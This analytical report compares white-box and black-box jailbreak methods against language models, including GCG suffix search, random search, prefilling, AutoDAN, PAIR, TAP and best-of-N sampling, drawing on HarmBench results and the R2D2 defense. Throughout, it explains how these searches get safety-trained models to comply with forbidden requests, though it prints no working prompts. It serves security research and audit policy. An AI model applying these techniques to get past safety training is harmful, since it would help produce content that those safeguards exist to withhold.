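# White-box and black-box red-teaming of language models: what the comparisons show

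## Levels of access and the search methods that use them

Red-teaming a language model means searching for inputs or conditions that make it misbehave. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and red-teamers try to find where that training fails. Some red-teamers can only type prompts and read the answers, as any user can. Others have the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and can follow every calculation between prompt and answer. This report examines how many more failures testers find when they can see inside the model.

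How white-box and black-box methods compare matters for deciding who gets to check language models, and with what access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reported that outside audits of leading models had relied mostly on typed queries and the replies to them, and argued that auditors need much more access. Yet in published results on language models, methods that use only text often match methods that use the model's internals, and sometimes beat them. This is surprising because testers with access to the weights easily do better on image classifiers. Understanding the results takes some knowledge of what each method does and what access it requires.

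### The ladder of access

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A tester with black-box access sends an input and sees only the text the model produces.

Grey-box access gives the tester more than black-box access does, but it doesn't reveal the model's weights. The interface may return probabilities along with the words, or it may let the tester write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue from them, which is known as prefilling.

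White-box access means having the model's weights. With them, a tester can compute gradients, which measure how quickly a chosen score, such as the probability of a particular answer, would change if each number in the input changed slightly. The tester can also read and alter activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing an output. The tester can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and then examine its outputs. Casper and colleagues add a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for documents, training data and the developer's own test results.

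Each search method has a least amount of access below which it cannot run.

| Least access needed | What it adds | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Inputs and answers | Hand-written prompts, PAIR, TAP, repeated sampling, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, inputs carried over from another model |
| Token probabilities | A number showing how near the model came to complying | Random search, AutoDAN |
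| Control of the answer's opening | The first words of the reply | Prefilling |
| Gradients | An estimate of how each change to the input would move a score | GCG |
| Activations | The model's intermediate states | Attacks on internal states, interpretability tools |
| Fine-tuning | A changed copy of the model | Training to bring out dormant abilities |

Researchers name the levels of access differently. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, count token probabilities as black-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues call them grey-box and would call a limited view of activations grey-box too. Vendors also don't grant the levels in order. OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through a web interface without showing them its weights. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) report in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*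 that Anthropic's interface at that time allowed prefilling but returned no probabilities. Vendors can also remove a level of access. Two earlier attacks on OpenAI's models depended on a setting that let users bias the model toward chosen tokens, and both stopped working when OpenAI changed how the setting affects the reported probabilities.

### Counting failures, and two kinds of failure

Nearly every comparison reports an attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a shared benchmark for attacks and defenses, define it for a single unwanted behavior:

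$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the behavior the tester wants to provoke, $g$ is the attack method and $f$ is the target model. The method produces $N$ test cases, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The model's response to test case $x_i$, cut off after $T$ tokens, is $f_T(x_i)$. The judge $c$ returns 1 if that response carries out the behavior and 0 otherwise. If three of ten test cases succeed, the ASR is 30%.

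The ASR given by the formula depends on the choice of $T$ and $c$. Earlier papers often used judges that searched the response for set phrases, and Mazeika and colleagues found that with such judges the choice of $T$ alone could change the ASR by up to 30%. They set $T$ to 512 tokens. Other papers use "ASR" to mean the share of requested behaviors for which at least one attempt worked. A method that succeeds on one attempt in ten for every behavior on the list scores 10% by the formula, but close to 100% by this second definition if it gets enough attempts.

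Either way, the tester has to be able to write $y$ down. This is easy for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to carry out a request it was trained to refuse, because the tester has a list of forbidden requests, can recognize a refusal, and needs only to find a wording that avoids it. But a model may also have hidden behaviors, such as a habit, a goal or a response to a secret phrase, that the tester does not know of in advance. The tester then has no target answer whose probability the search could maximize. Casper and colleagues consider typed queries especially weak for finding hidden behaviors, since the space of possible inputs is too large to cover and testers must rely on rules of thumb about which ones are relevant.

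Internal access need not be equally useful in every test. A tester trying to get past a refusal can only use the internals to find a better wording, but one searching for a hidden behavior might also use them to work out what to look for. Researchers test this by planting behaviors in models and asking auditors to find them. Most of the well-known search methods come from work on jailbreaks, where the target is known.

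### GCG, a search guided by gradients

The standard white-box method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for a suffix to add to it, a string of tokens that usually looks like gibberish.

A search needs a score to improve. The obvious one would be the probability that the model gives some particular harmful answer, but a request has many acceptable answers, and a suffix fitted to one of them would be tied to one request. Zou and colleagues aimed instead at the opening of the reply, a short phrase that agrees to help and repeats the request. They had observed that once a model begins in this way it tends to go on. The loss, the quantity that the search tries to make small, is

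$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

where $x_{1:n}$ are the tokens of the input, suffix included, and $x^{*}$ are the $H$ tokens of the wanted opening. A likelier opening means a lower loss.

In each round, the program represents every suffix token as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in the current token's place and 0 everywhere else. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to these vectors to estimate how the loss would change for every possible single-token swap in the suffix. For each position, it keeps the 256 tokens with the lowest estimated loss, which gives 5,120 possible swaps for a 20-token suffix. It then draws 512 of these swaps at random, runs each altered input through the model to compute its true loss, and adopts the swap with the lowest true loss.

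Zou and colleagues ran 500 rounds of 512 model evaluations each, so producing one 20-token suffix took 256,000 evaluations. The 500 gradient computations add little computation by comparison.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) notes that GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist candidate swaps, then chooses the one with the lowest measured loss. The paper's method replaces the computed gradient with a predicted one and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged, which is possible because the shortlist need not be exact.

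How a method uses the shortlist, however, matters a great deal. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position in the suffix and tries all its candidates there, while GCG spreads the same number of candidates over every position. Zou and colleagues compared the two with PEZ and GBDA, which also use gradients, on a task in which the model had to produce an exact harmful string. All four methods had the same access. On Vicuna-7B, an open model, AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 3% and 57%. PEZ and GBDA scored zero on both models.

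Testers without access to a model's weights can still use GCG through a transfer attack. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes against several open models at once, over 25 requests, and then used them on closed models. By trying several suffixes in turn, they got harmful replies to 86.6% of requests from GPT-3.5, 46.9% from GPT-4 and 2.1% from Claude 2. More optimization did not always help, because after many rounds a suffix could overfit to the open models. The attack was also less successful on later models. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) took 50 GCG jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on newer versions of the GPT models. Four worked on GPT-3.5 and none on GPT-4. They suggest that vendors may have patched their models against GCG, or that meaningless strings transfer poorly.

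### Searching on probabilities alone

Much of GCG's procedure can be kept without the gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. They started with a suffix of 25 tokens. At each step, the program changed a few neighboring tokens at a random position, queried the model, and kept the change only if it raised the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure". They allowed up to 10,000 steps and up to ten restarts, though one run was usually enough. The search needs only that probability from each query and never uses the model's weights.

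For the harder models, they added what they call self-transfer, starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. They then reached a 100% success rate on 50 harmful requests, as judged by GPT-4, against Llama-3-Instruct-8B, GPT-4o and all three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The best earlier rates they list are 92% for the smallest Llama-2 and, in tests that used other requests, 30% and 38% for the two larger ones.

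These figures are not a clean comparison of random search with gradients, because the method also used a long, handwritten template of rules for how the model must answer. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template scored 100% with no search at all. It may also explain why such a crude score was good enough. Zou and colleagues had warned against targeting only the first token, because a suffix that changed the subject to something harmless would make an agreeable first word just as likely. The template makes such a change of subject less likely because it dictates the layout of the whole reply.

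Where the interface allows prefilling, the tester does not need even random search. The tester can directly write the opening of the response that GCG uses 256,000 evaluations to make more likely. Andriushchenko and colleagues used prefilling, without any optimization, to reach a 100% attack success rate on several Claude models, including Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) keeps GCG's loss but searches with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate prompts and breeds the next generation from the better ones. Liu and colleagues wanted readable prompts because GCG's gibberish is easy to filter out. A language model assigns it a very low probability (high "perplexity"), and a filter can reject any such input.

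The search starts with one jailbreak prompt written by users, which a language model rewords into many versions to form the initial population. A prompt's fitness is the log-probability of the wanted opening, the same quantity as in GCG with the sign reversed. In each round, the fittest few prompts pass through unchanged. The program fills the remaining places by drawing parents at random, with better odds for fitter ones, and exchanging sentences between pairs of them. A language model then rewords some of the offspring as mutation. The algorithm also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed with the word's score from the previous round. High-scoring words replace their near-synonyms in other prompts. The run ends when the target's reply contains none of the phrases on a list of refusals, or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

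AutoDAN needs the probability of every token in the opening but no gradients. Liu and colleagues justified this by arguing that the words of a jailbreak prompt have no direct relation to the gradient of the loss. Whether or not this is strictly true, comparing GCG and AutoDAN is useful because they optimize the same quantity with different access. The comparison is not a controlled experiment, though, because AutoDAN starts from a prompt that already works on some models, while GCG starts from a row of exclamation marks.

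### A second model as the attacker

A tester who sees only a model's text output needs a separate way to score attempts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) describes PAIR, which uses a judge model for this. In PAIR, one language model attacks another in a four-step loop. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the judge scores the answer. If the answer does not count as a jailbreak, the prompt, answer and score go back to the attacker, which assesses the attempt in writing and then writes a new prompt. The attacker's context includes all earlier attempts, but the target receives only the current prompt.

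Chao and colleagues gave the attacker one of three sets of instructions, built around logical argument, appeals to authority and role-play. They found that many short conversations worked better than fewer long ones, so they ran 30 separate conversations of at most three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries. On 100 behaviors, PAIR succeeded for 88% on Vicuna-13B, with an average of ten queries per success, 48% on GPT-4 and 4% on Llama-2. For comparison, they ran GCG on the two open models, and it succeeded for 56% on Vicuna and 2% on Llama-2, using about 256,000 queries per behavior. Each PAIR query takes more computation than a GCG query, though, because PAIR's target writes up to 150 tokens and the attacker and judge also have to run, while GCG needs only one pass through the model for each candidate.

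Mehrotra and colleagues extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning, or TAP. The attacker writes four variations of each prompt it has kept. An evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request. The rest go to the target, and the evaluator scores the answers. If none is a jailbreak, TAP keeps the ten best prompts and branches again, for at most ten rounds. PAIR is the special case with one variation per prompt and no pruning.

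They also removed TAP's parts one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Full TAP succeeded on 84% of requests, using 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, it succeeded on only 48%, even though they repeated that version 40 times per request to make up for its using fewer queries. Without the check that removes off-topic prompts, it succeeded on 72% and used 55.4 queries. They suggest that the success rate fell in this last case because TAP keeps only ten prompts per round, so off-topic prompts can crowd out those that still make the forbidden request.

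### Repeated sampling and trained attackers

Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so a model may refuse a request nine times and answer it the tenth. Repeated sampling, or best-of-N, exploits this. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes such an attack as a combination of a way to encode the request as a prompt and a search that draws N samples and keeps the first success. In the original version, the encoding randomly changes characters in the request. The procedure does not use failed attempts to guide later ones.

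Because the attempts do not build on each other, their success rate has an exact formula. Suppose that a tester has stored $m$ attempts for each of $K$ behaviors, and that $s_i$ of the attempts at behavior $i$ succeeded. Now draw $N$ of the stored attempts at random, one after another. Multiplying the chance that the first is a failure by the chance that the second is one too, and so on, gives the chance that all $N$ fail. *Depth, Not Breadth* averages this over the behaviors and subtracts it from 1, which in product form reads

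$$\mathrm{ASR}(N)=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\;\prod_{j=0}^{N-1}\frac{m-s_i-j}{m-j}$$

If two of 100 stored attempts at a single behavior succeed, the chance of at least one success is 2% with one attempt, 19% with ten and 75% with fifty. A 98% refusal rate therefore gives little protection against an attacker who keeps trying. The calculation describes a real attacker only if the attempts differ from one another, and *Depth, Not Breadth* notes that this difference has to come from randomness in the encoding, the target or the target's defenses.

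Successes found this way are often luck. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) resent text prompts that had produced a harmful reply, 100 times each, and at the usual randomness setting they worked about 30% of the time. It also reported that success grows with the number of attempts, N, along a power law, a smooth curve that would let testers forecast the effect of thousands of attempts from a few hundred. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law, which makes such forecasts look less reliable. A later report had found that growth becomes exponential at large N, but *Escaping Alignment* attributes that result to the limited size of the datasets used.

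The remaining family of methods trains the attacker. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) laid out a sequence of four options that later work still follows. A language model can write test questions from an instruction alone, write more after seeing examples of questions that caused failures, train on those examples, or learn by reinforcement. In reinforcement learning, each question $x$ receives a reward $r(x,y)$ based on how harmful the target's reply $y$ is, and training raises the attacker's expected reward. The reward comes from a classifier that recognizes harmful text in general, so the tester does not have to name a particular forbidden request. This helps a little in finding failures nobody listed, but only those the classifier can recognize.

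Current versions differ mainly in how they score. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on many different adversarial goals, each with its own scoring guide for the judge, and then tests it on goals not used in training. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a judge scores the attacker's prompt as well as the target's reply. It can also score the attacker's written reasoning, which matters because safety-trained models often recognize the task as an attack and censor their output. That attacker and the one Nasr and colleagues built both use GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same goal and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

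This kind of training computes gradients for the attacker's weights but uses only the target's text output, so it requires the lowest level of access.

### What a black-box win can show

Suppose that PAIR beats GCG on some model. A reader might conclude that gradients are worthless for finding jailbreaks. Perhaps they are, but the result cannot show it. A tester who has the weights can run PAIR as well as anyone else, by typing prompts, reading answers and ignoring the rest. If $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of procedures that need only text and $\mathcal{W}$ the set open to somebody with the weights, then $\mathcal{B}\subset\mathcal{W}$, and for the same target, judge and budget

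$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{W}}\mathrm{ASR}(a)\;\ge\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{B}}\mathrm{ASR}(a)$$

An attacker with white-box access can also use any black-box method, so the extra access can't put them at a disadvantage. When a text-only method beats a gradient method, the difference must come from their algorithms, objectives or budgets.

Researchers studying image classifiers turned this reasoning into a diagnostic test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises anyone who proposes a defense to attack it both with and without gradients. The attacks without gradients should almost always do worse, both on average and on each image. If they do better, that is strong evidence of "gradient masking", meaning that the defense has made the gradients uninformative without removing the weakness. On this view, a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box attack shows that the white-box attack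 needs to be fixed.

The results for language models fit this reading fairly well, because success rates vary widely among methods with equal access. Among methods that use gradients, Zou and colleagues measured 3% for AutoPrompt and 57% for GCG. Among methods that use only text, Mehrotra and colleagues measured 44% for PAIR and 84% for TAP on GPT-4 Turbo. Given this variation, a gap between two levels of access is weak evidence about the effect of access unless everything else is equal, and it seldom is. On Llama-2-7B, Chao and colleagues report 4% for PAIR and 2% for GCG, which would suggest that gradients are useless, but Mehrotra and colleagues, using different requests and a different judge, report 0% for PAIR and 54% for GCG.

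The dominance argument shows that the best procedure with access to the weights is at least as good as the best one without it, but not how much better it is, and the difference may be zero. The argument also counts procedures that nobody has invented, whereas a real tester has a few weeks and must pick one. A tester who has the weights and spends those weeks on GCG may well find less than a colleague who has only a chat window but is good at role-play. The guarantee that access never hurts therefore applies only to testers who choose well.

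A success rate also doesn't show which failures a method finds. Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive against language models, but their stronger point seems to be that white-box methods find different failures. A person or a language model writing prompts would almost never produce the gibberish that GCG does. If two methods each succeed on half the requests, the overlap between those halves matters to the tester, and ASR does not measure it.

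### Why gradients help less with text

On images, gradient attacks work so well that nobody doubts the value of access. Text gets in their way because tokens are discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token is slightly different from another, so every change to a prompt is a jump. The gradient describes what would happen after a very small step. To judge a swap, GCG extends that description in a straight line all the way to the new token:

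$$\mathcal{L}(e_v)\approx\mathcal{L}(e_i)+(e_v-e_i)^{\top}\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for the current token and $e_v$ the vector for its replacement. This is accurate when the two lie close together and can be badly wrong when they do not. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds that a ranking by this estimate mixes up the direction of a swap with its length, so that a long jump in a poor direction can come out ahead of a short one in a good direction.

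*ADAPT* (2026) measured how well GCG's gradient estimate predicts which token swaps lower the loss, though its task was to find texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, not to jailbreak it. Useful swaps were overrepresented at the very top of the gradient ranking but spread almost evenly through the middle, where a token's rank barely predicted whether it would help. This explains why GCG tests 512 candidates a round. *GlitchMiner* (2024) observes that both AutoPrompt and GCG depend on large batches to make up for inaccurate predictions.

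A weak search can make a model look safer than it is. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried the leading text attacks of the time on Vicuna, letting them change up to 30 tokens. The better one, ARCA, succeeded 8% of the time, against 84% on GPT-2, which had no safety training. To check whether the low rate meant that the safety training worked, they ran the attacks on cases where brute-force search had already shown that a successful input existed. The attacks failed to find it there too. On models that accept pictures, where gradients can adjust every pixel smoothly, attacks succeeded easily. GCG appeared a month later and did far better on text, but in 2025 Nasr and colleagues still called gradient attacks on language models "unreliable" and recommended methods that work on the text directly.

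Attackers can avoid the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens by altering the model's activations directly, since these vary smoothly. Casper and colleagues consider such attacks especially useful for language models for this reason. But there may be no typed input that would produce the altered activations, so a successful attack warns of a possible weakness without showing that a prompt could exploit it.

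GCG's other weakness is its objective. The tester wants a harmful answer, but the loss measures the probability of a compliant opening. A harmful answer usually follows such an opening, but a strong search will find the cases where it does not. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) reports a similar failure with a different objective, which was to make a list of stock refusals unlikely. The search met it by getting Llama-2 to refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, which the list did not include. *AdvPrefix* (2024) divides the more ordinary failures into incomplete answers, in which the model writes the wanted opening and then stops or adds a refusal, and unfaithful answers, in which it writes about a harmless version of the subject.

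*AdvPrefix* also shows how much the choice of objective affects the success rate. With GCG as the search method and the same level of access, a better objective raised the success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 14.5% to 84.2% under one judge and from 27.8% to 82.2% under another. An estimate of the value of gradients based on the lower figures would have been too low by a factor of three to six.

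PAIR and TAP don't have this problem, because their judge scores the whole answer. Comparing PAIR with GCG therefore changes both the access and the objective. Later methods make it possible to separate the two. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the gradients but drops the fixed opening. It samples answers from the target, scores them for harmfulness and uses those scores to steer the search. *ECHO* (2026) also optimizes the harmfulness of the model's actual response, but with black-box access.

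## HarmBench and later shared benchmarks

Until 2024, most comparisons of attacks came from researchers who had just developed one of them. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different test setups in the earlier papers, which overlapped too little for anyone to rank the methods. Their benchmark, HarmBench, released in February 2024, was the first large comparison to run many attacks through the same test. It covered 18 methods, 33 models and 510 unwanted behaviors.

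### How HarmBench scores an attack

HarmBench includes 400 behaviors for text-only models. Of these, 200 are self-contained requests, 100 are requests for copyrighted text, and 100 come with background material, such as a fictional voter's profile for tailored disinformation. Another 110 behaviors involve images.

For each behavior, the attack method generates test cases, the target answers them, and a judge evaluates the first 512 tokens of each answer. The target always picks its most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't affect the results. The judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of cases. A clear attempt at the behavior counts as a success even if it is flawed, such as code with bugs, because the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model will comply, not how capable it is. Mazeika and colleagues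 also required developers to use a different judge while building an attack, so that nobody could tune a method to the official one.

Requests for copyrighted text are judged by a stricter rule: the answer must contain the actual passage, which a program checks against stored fingerprints of the original. Most attacks score below 10% on these requests, perhaps because smaller models haven't memorized the texts well enough to reproduce them. Since copyright makes up a quarter of the text behaviors, a method that succeeded on everything except copyright would score about 75% overall. The highest figure in the full results is 75.0%. Where several methods score between 65% and 75% on the same model, they are close to this ceiling, and it is hard to distinguish them with this benchmark.

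### The averages

GCG had the highest published average, at 54.3%, but the averages cover different sets of models. GCG needs the weights, and its average covers 19 open models. The averages for PAIR and TAP also include two more open models and eight closed ones, including three versions of Claude on which attacks rarely worked. The right-hand column below shows each average recalculated over the 19 models that all the methods attacked.

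| Method | Access to the target | Published average | Average on the same 19 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradients | 54.3% | 54.3% |
| AutoDAN | Token probabilities | 52.7% | 52.3% |
| TAP-Transfer | None during the search | 48.3% | 53.6% |
| TAP | Text | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| AutoPrompt | Gradients | 43.7% | 43.7% |
| PAIR | Text | 40.7% | 45.7% |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | Token probabilities | 38.3% | 37.9% |
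| UAT | Gradients | 30.8% | 30.8% |
| GBDA | Gradients | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| PEZ | Gradients | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| The request itself, unaltered | Text | 25.3% | 29.3% |

For TAP-Transfer, Mazeika and colleagues ran TAP against GPT-4, then sent the resulting prompts, unchanged, to all the other models. On the 19 open models, those prompts succeeded at a rate within one percentage point of GCG's, even though GCG used each target's gradients and ran a new search for every request.

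Simple sampling did not match GCG here. In Stochastic Few-Shot, a language model writes a pool of prompts, then writes more using the best ones as examples. The best are those for which the target gave the highest probability to the opening of a compliant answer. This method's ASR averaged 38.3%, compared with 25.4% for a version with no examples or feedback. HarmBench's ASR does not count a sampler's whole set of attempts as a success just because one of them worked.

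The older gradient-based methods PEZ, GBDA and UAT did little better on average than asking directly for the forbidden content. GCG, which had the same access to the model, scored 25 points higher than a direct request. The method with the best average therefore used gradients, although most gradient-based methods performed poorly.

### The ranking depends on the target

GCG beats the best of PAIR, TAP and TAP-Transfer on 13 of the 19 models. On three of the 13, its margin is 0.2 points, or about one behavior in 400. With AutoDAN included in the comparison, GCG comes first on only eight models. For the GCG-Transfer results in the table below, Mazeika and colleagues optimized suffixes on Llama 2 7B and 13B and Vicuna 7B and 13B together, then tested them on every model. The GCG-Transfer results for Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B therefore come from suffixes optimized partly on the target itself.

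| Target | GCG | GCG-Transfer | AutoDAN | PAIR | TAP | TAP-Transfer | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5% | 19.7% | 0.5% | 9.3% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.0% | 54.9% | 65.5% | 47.5% | 54.8% | 62.1% | 19.8% |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0% | 60.1% | 71.0% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 60.3% | 39.0% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 58.9% | 72.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% | 65.8% | 61.3% |
| Zephyr 7B | 69.5% | 61.1% | 75.0% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 69.3% | 65.8% |
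| R2D2 | 5.5% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4 (0613) | – | 22.0% | – | 39.3% | 43.0% | 54.8% | 21.0% |

GCG has the highest average only because of its results on Llama 2. It scored between 30% and 37.5% on the three sizes of that model, while PAIR, TAP and TAP-Transfer scored at most 16.3% and AutoDAN scored below 3%. Without those three models, the averages are 61.9% for AutoDAN, 61.6% for TAP-Transfer, 58.5% for TAP and 58.3% for GCG.

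Meta's training of Llama 2 may explain this. Meta put the model through several rounds of manual red-teaming, in which people write attacks and the developer trains the model to resist them. People write readable prompts, as PAIR and TAP do, but they don't write strings like those GCG finds. Model size does not seem to matter. Mazeika and colleagues compared models of 7 to 70 billion parameters within six families and found no relation between size and resistance, but large differences between families.

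On Orca 2 7B, GCG scored 46.0% using the model's own gradients, while suffixes that GCG had found on Llama 2 and Vicuna models scored 60.1%. Better suffixes therefore existed, but the search with full access failed to find them. On SOLAR, GCG did worse than a plain request. SOLAR's developers took no specific safety measures in training it, so it complied with most requests anyway, and the gibberish suffix may only have disrupted its responses.

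When GCG wins a comparison, its use of gradients may not be the reason. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), a study of attacks on tool-using models, replaced GCG's gradient signal with random choices and found that the attack worked about as well on a Qwen model.

GCG has to rely on transfer against closed models. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, its transferred suffixes succeeded 22.0% of the time, one percentage point more than the plain request and far below TAP-Transfer's 54.8%. This comparison favors TAP-Transfer because its prompts came from a search against GPT-4. On Claude 1, the transferred suffixes did better, at 12.1% against 10.0% for PAIR and 1.5% for TAP-Transfer, though Anthropic's interface also applied filters that the testers could not switch off.

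### Weaker attackers than the originals

HarmBench probably understates what PAIR and TAP can do. Several methods originally used closed models to write prompts or evaluate answers. Mazeika and colleagues replaced these with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, to save money and make the methods' use of computing power comparable. They acknowledged that this could make the methods less effective.

HarmBench's own results suggest how much the choice of judge mattered. Its TAP runs used Mixtral both to write prompts and to judge them during the search, while TAP-Transfer used Mixtral to write them and GPT-4 to judge. On the 200 self-contained requests, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 41.7% of the time and TAP-Transfer 81.9%. Mehrotra and colleagues had reported 84% for the original TAP on GPT-4 Turbo, using other requests. The judge was not the only difference between the two runs, because TAP-Transfer's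 prompts came from a search against GPT-4, which may or may not have been the same version. But a gap of 40 points makes it hard to treat HarmBench's TAP scores as a measure of what text-only access allows.

GCG had no such handicap, because it needs no helper model and Mazeika and colleagues ran it with full access to gradients. The 19-model averages therefore suggest that GCG finished slightly ahead of methods running below their full strength. Mazeika and colleagues had reasons for the substitution, but it matters to anyone who cites HarmBench as evidence that white-box attacks are better.

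### R2D2, a model trained against GCG

The white-box method failed almost completely on one target, a model that Mazeika and colleagues built themselves using a training method they call Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 is a form of adversarial training, which means attacking a model during training and teaching it to withstand the attacks. The researchers chose GCG for these attacks because it was the most effective method against robust models such as Llama 2.

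GCG was too slow to use directly in training, since a single test case took about 20 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model. HarmBench therefore kept a pool of 180 test cases and continued to improve them as the model changed. Each of the 500 training steps drew eight cases from the pool, ran five rounds of GCG on them against the current model, and then updated the model's weights. Every 50 steps, the program reset a fifth of the pool to keep the cases varied.

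For a test case $x_i$ whose wanted opening is $t_i$, the update used two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t_i\mid x_i)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x_i)$$

Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the text $t$ after the input $x$. Lowering the first loss makes the compliant opening less likely, which is the opposite of GCG's objective. Lowering the second makes a fixed refusal more likely. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

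Zephyr 7B is the natural comparison because it comes from the same base model as R2D2 but without this training. GCG succeeded 69.5% of the time on Zephyr and 5.5% on R2D2, while TAP succeeded 66.5% of the time on Zephyr and 60.8% on R2D2. On the 200 self-contained requests, GCG never succeeded against R2D2, while TAP succeeded 76.5% of the time. A tester who used only GCG would have ranked R2D2 the safest model in the benchmark by a wide margin.

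### Masked gradients or a narrow defense?

An expert on image classifiers would suspect gradient masking here, in which a defense spoils the gradients but leaves the weakness in place. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. After repairing the gradients, they broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

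They described several ways in which a defense can mask gradients. It may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. It may add randomness, so that the gradient from one run is wrong for the next. Or it may chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For the first case, they ran the defense unchanged to compute the output, but replaced the step that lacked a usable derivative with a smooth approximation to compute the gradient.

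They also listed symptoms of masking: one large step works better than many small ones, random guessing finds failures that gradients miss, or an attack with no limit on how far it may change the image still succeeds less than 100% of the time. Another symptom is a black-box attack beating a white-box one, which happens to an extreme degree with R2D2. On images, suspicions of masking have usually been justified. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the field has produced more than 9,000 papers, yet gradient descent still easily fools a classifier whose weights the attacker has.

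R2D2 has no rounding step, added randomness or long loop that would mask its gradients, and Athalye and colleagues did not think that adversarial training masked gradients in the image defense they checked. But a network can also develop misleading gradients during training, so R2D2's design does not rule out masking. A simpler possibility is that R2D2 learned to resist little besides the one kind of attack it saw in training, a request followed by an optimized string.

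If R2D2's gradients are masked, a search that does not use them should still find suffixes that work. If R2D2 instead learned to reject the form of the attack, suffixes should fail however the attacker finds them, and prompts of another form should work.

The evidence mostly favors the second explanation. Suffixes transferred from other models were made without R2D2's gradients, and they succeeded 0.0% of the time, against 61.1% on Zephyr. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked R2D2 with random search, which uses no gradients. Their usual template succeeded 8% of the time by itself and only 12% with an optimized suffix. They then switched to a prompt structure that includes an example of unsafe behavior for the model to imitate. This succeeded 90% of the time without any search, and adding random search raised the rate to 100%. They used 50 requests and a different judge, but those differences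 can hardly explain a jump from 12% to 90%.

In HarmBench's table, plain requests succeeded against R2D2 14.2% of the time, more than twice as often as the same requests with suffixes that GCG had optimized against that model. With background material included, the rates were 48% for plain requests and 21% for GCG. The optimized suffixes themselves seem to have triggered refusals.

Not all the results fit the masking explanation. GCG could not lower its loss on R2D2, which is consistent with masking but also with real resistance to suffixes. AutoDAN uses neither gradients nor gibberish, yet it reached only 17.0%. It does try to raise the probability of a compliant opening, which R2D2's training lowered, so a search guided by this probability might get no signal anywhere, with or without gradients. However, Stochastic Few-Shot picks its examples by the same kind of score and reached 43.5%,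 compared with 7.2% for the version without examples or feedback. The score apparently still helped when the prompts were varied enough.

None of these tests measured R2D2's gradients, so some masking may also be present, but overfitting to one attack explains most of the results. R2D2's developers trained it on the output of one program, and the same program then found little. The 5.5% and 60.8% figures therefore do not show that text-only access beats access to the weights. A white-box tester who had tried another prompt structure, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did with token probabilities, would have broken the model easily.

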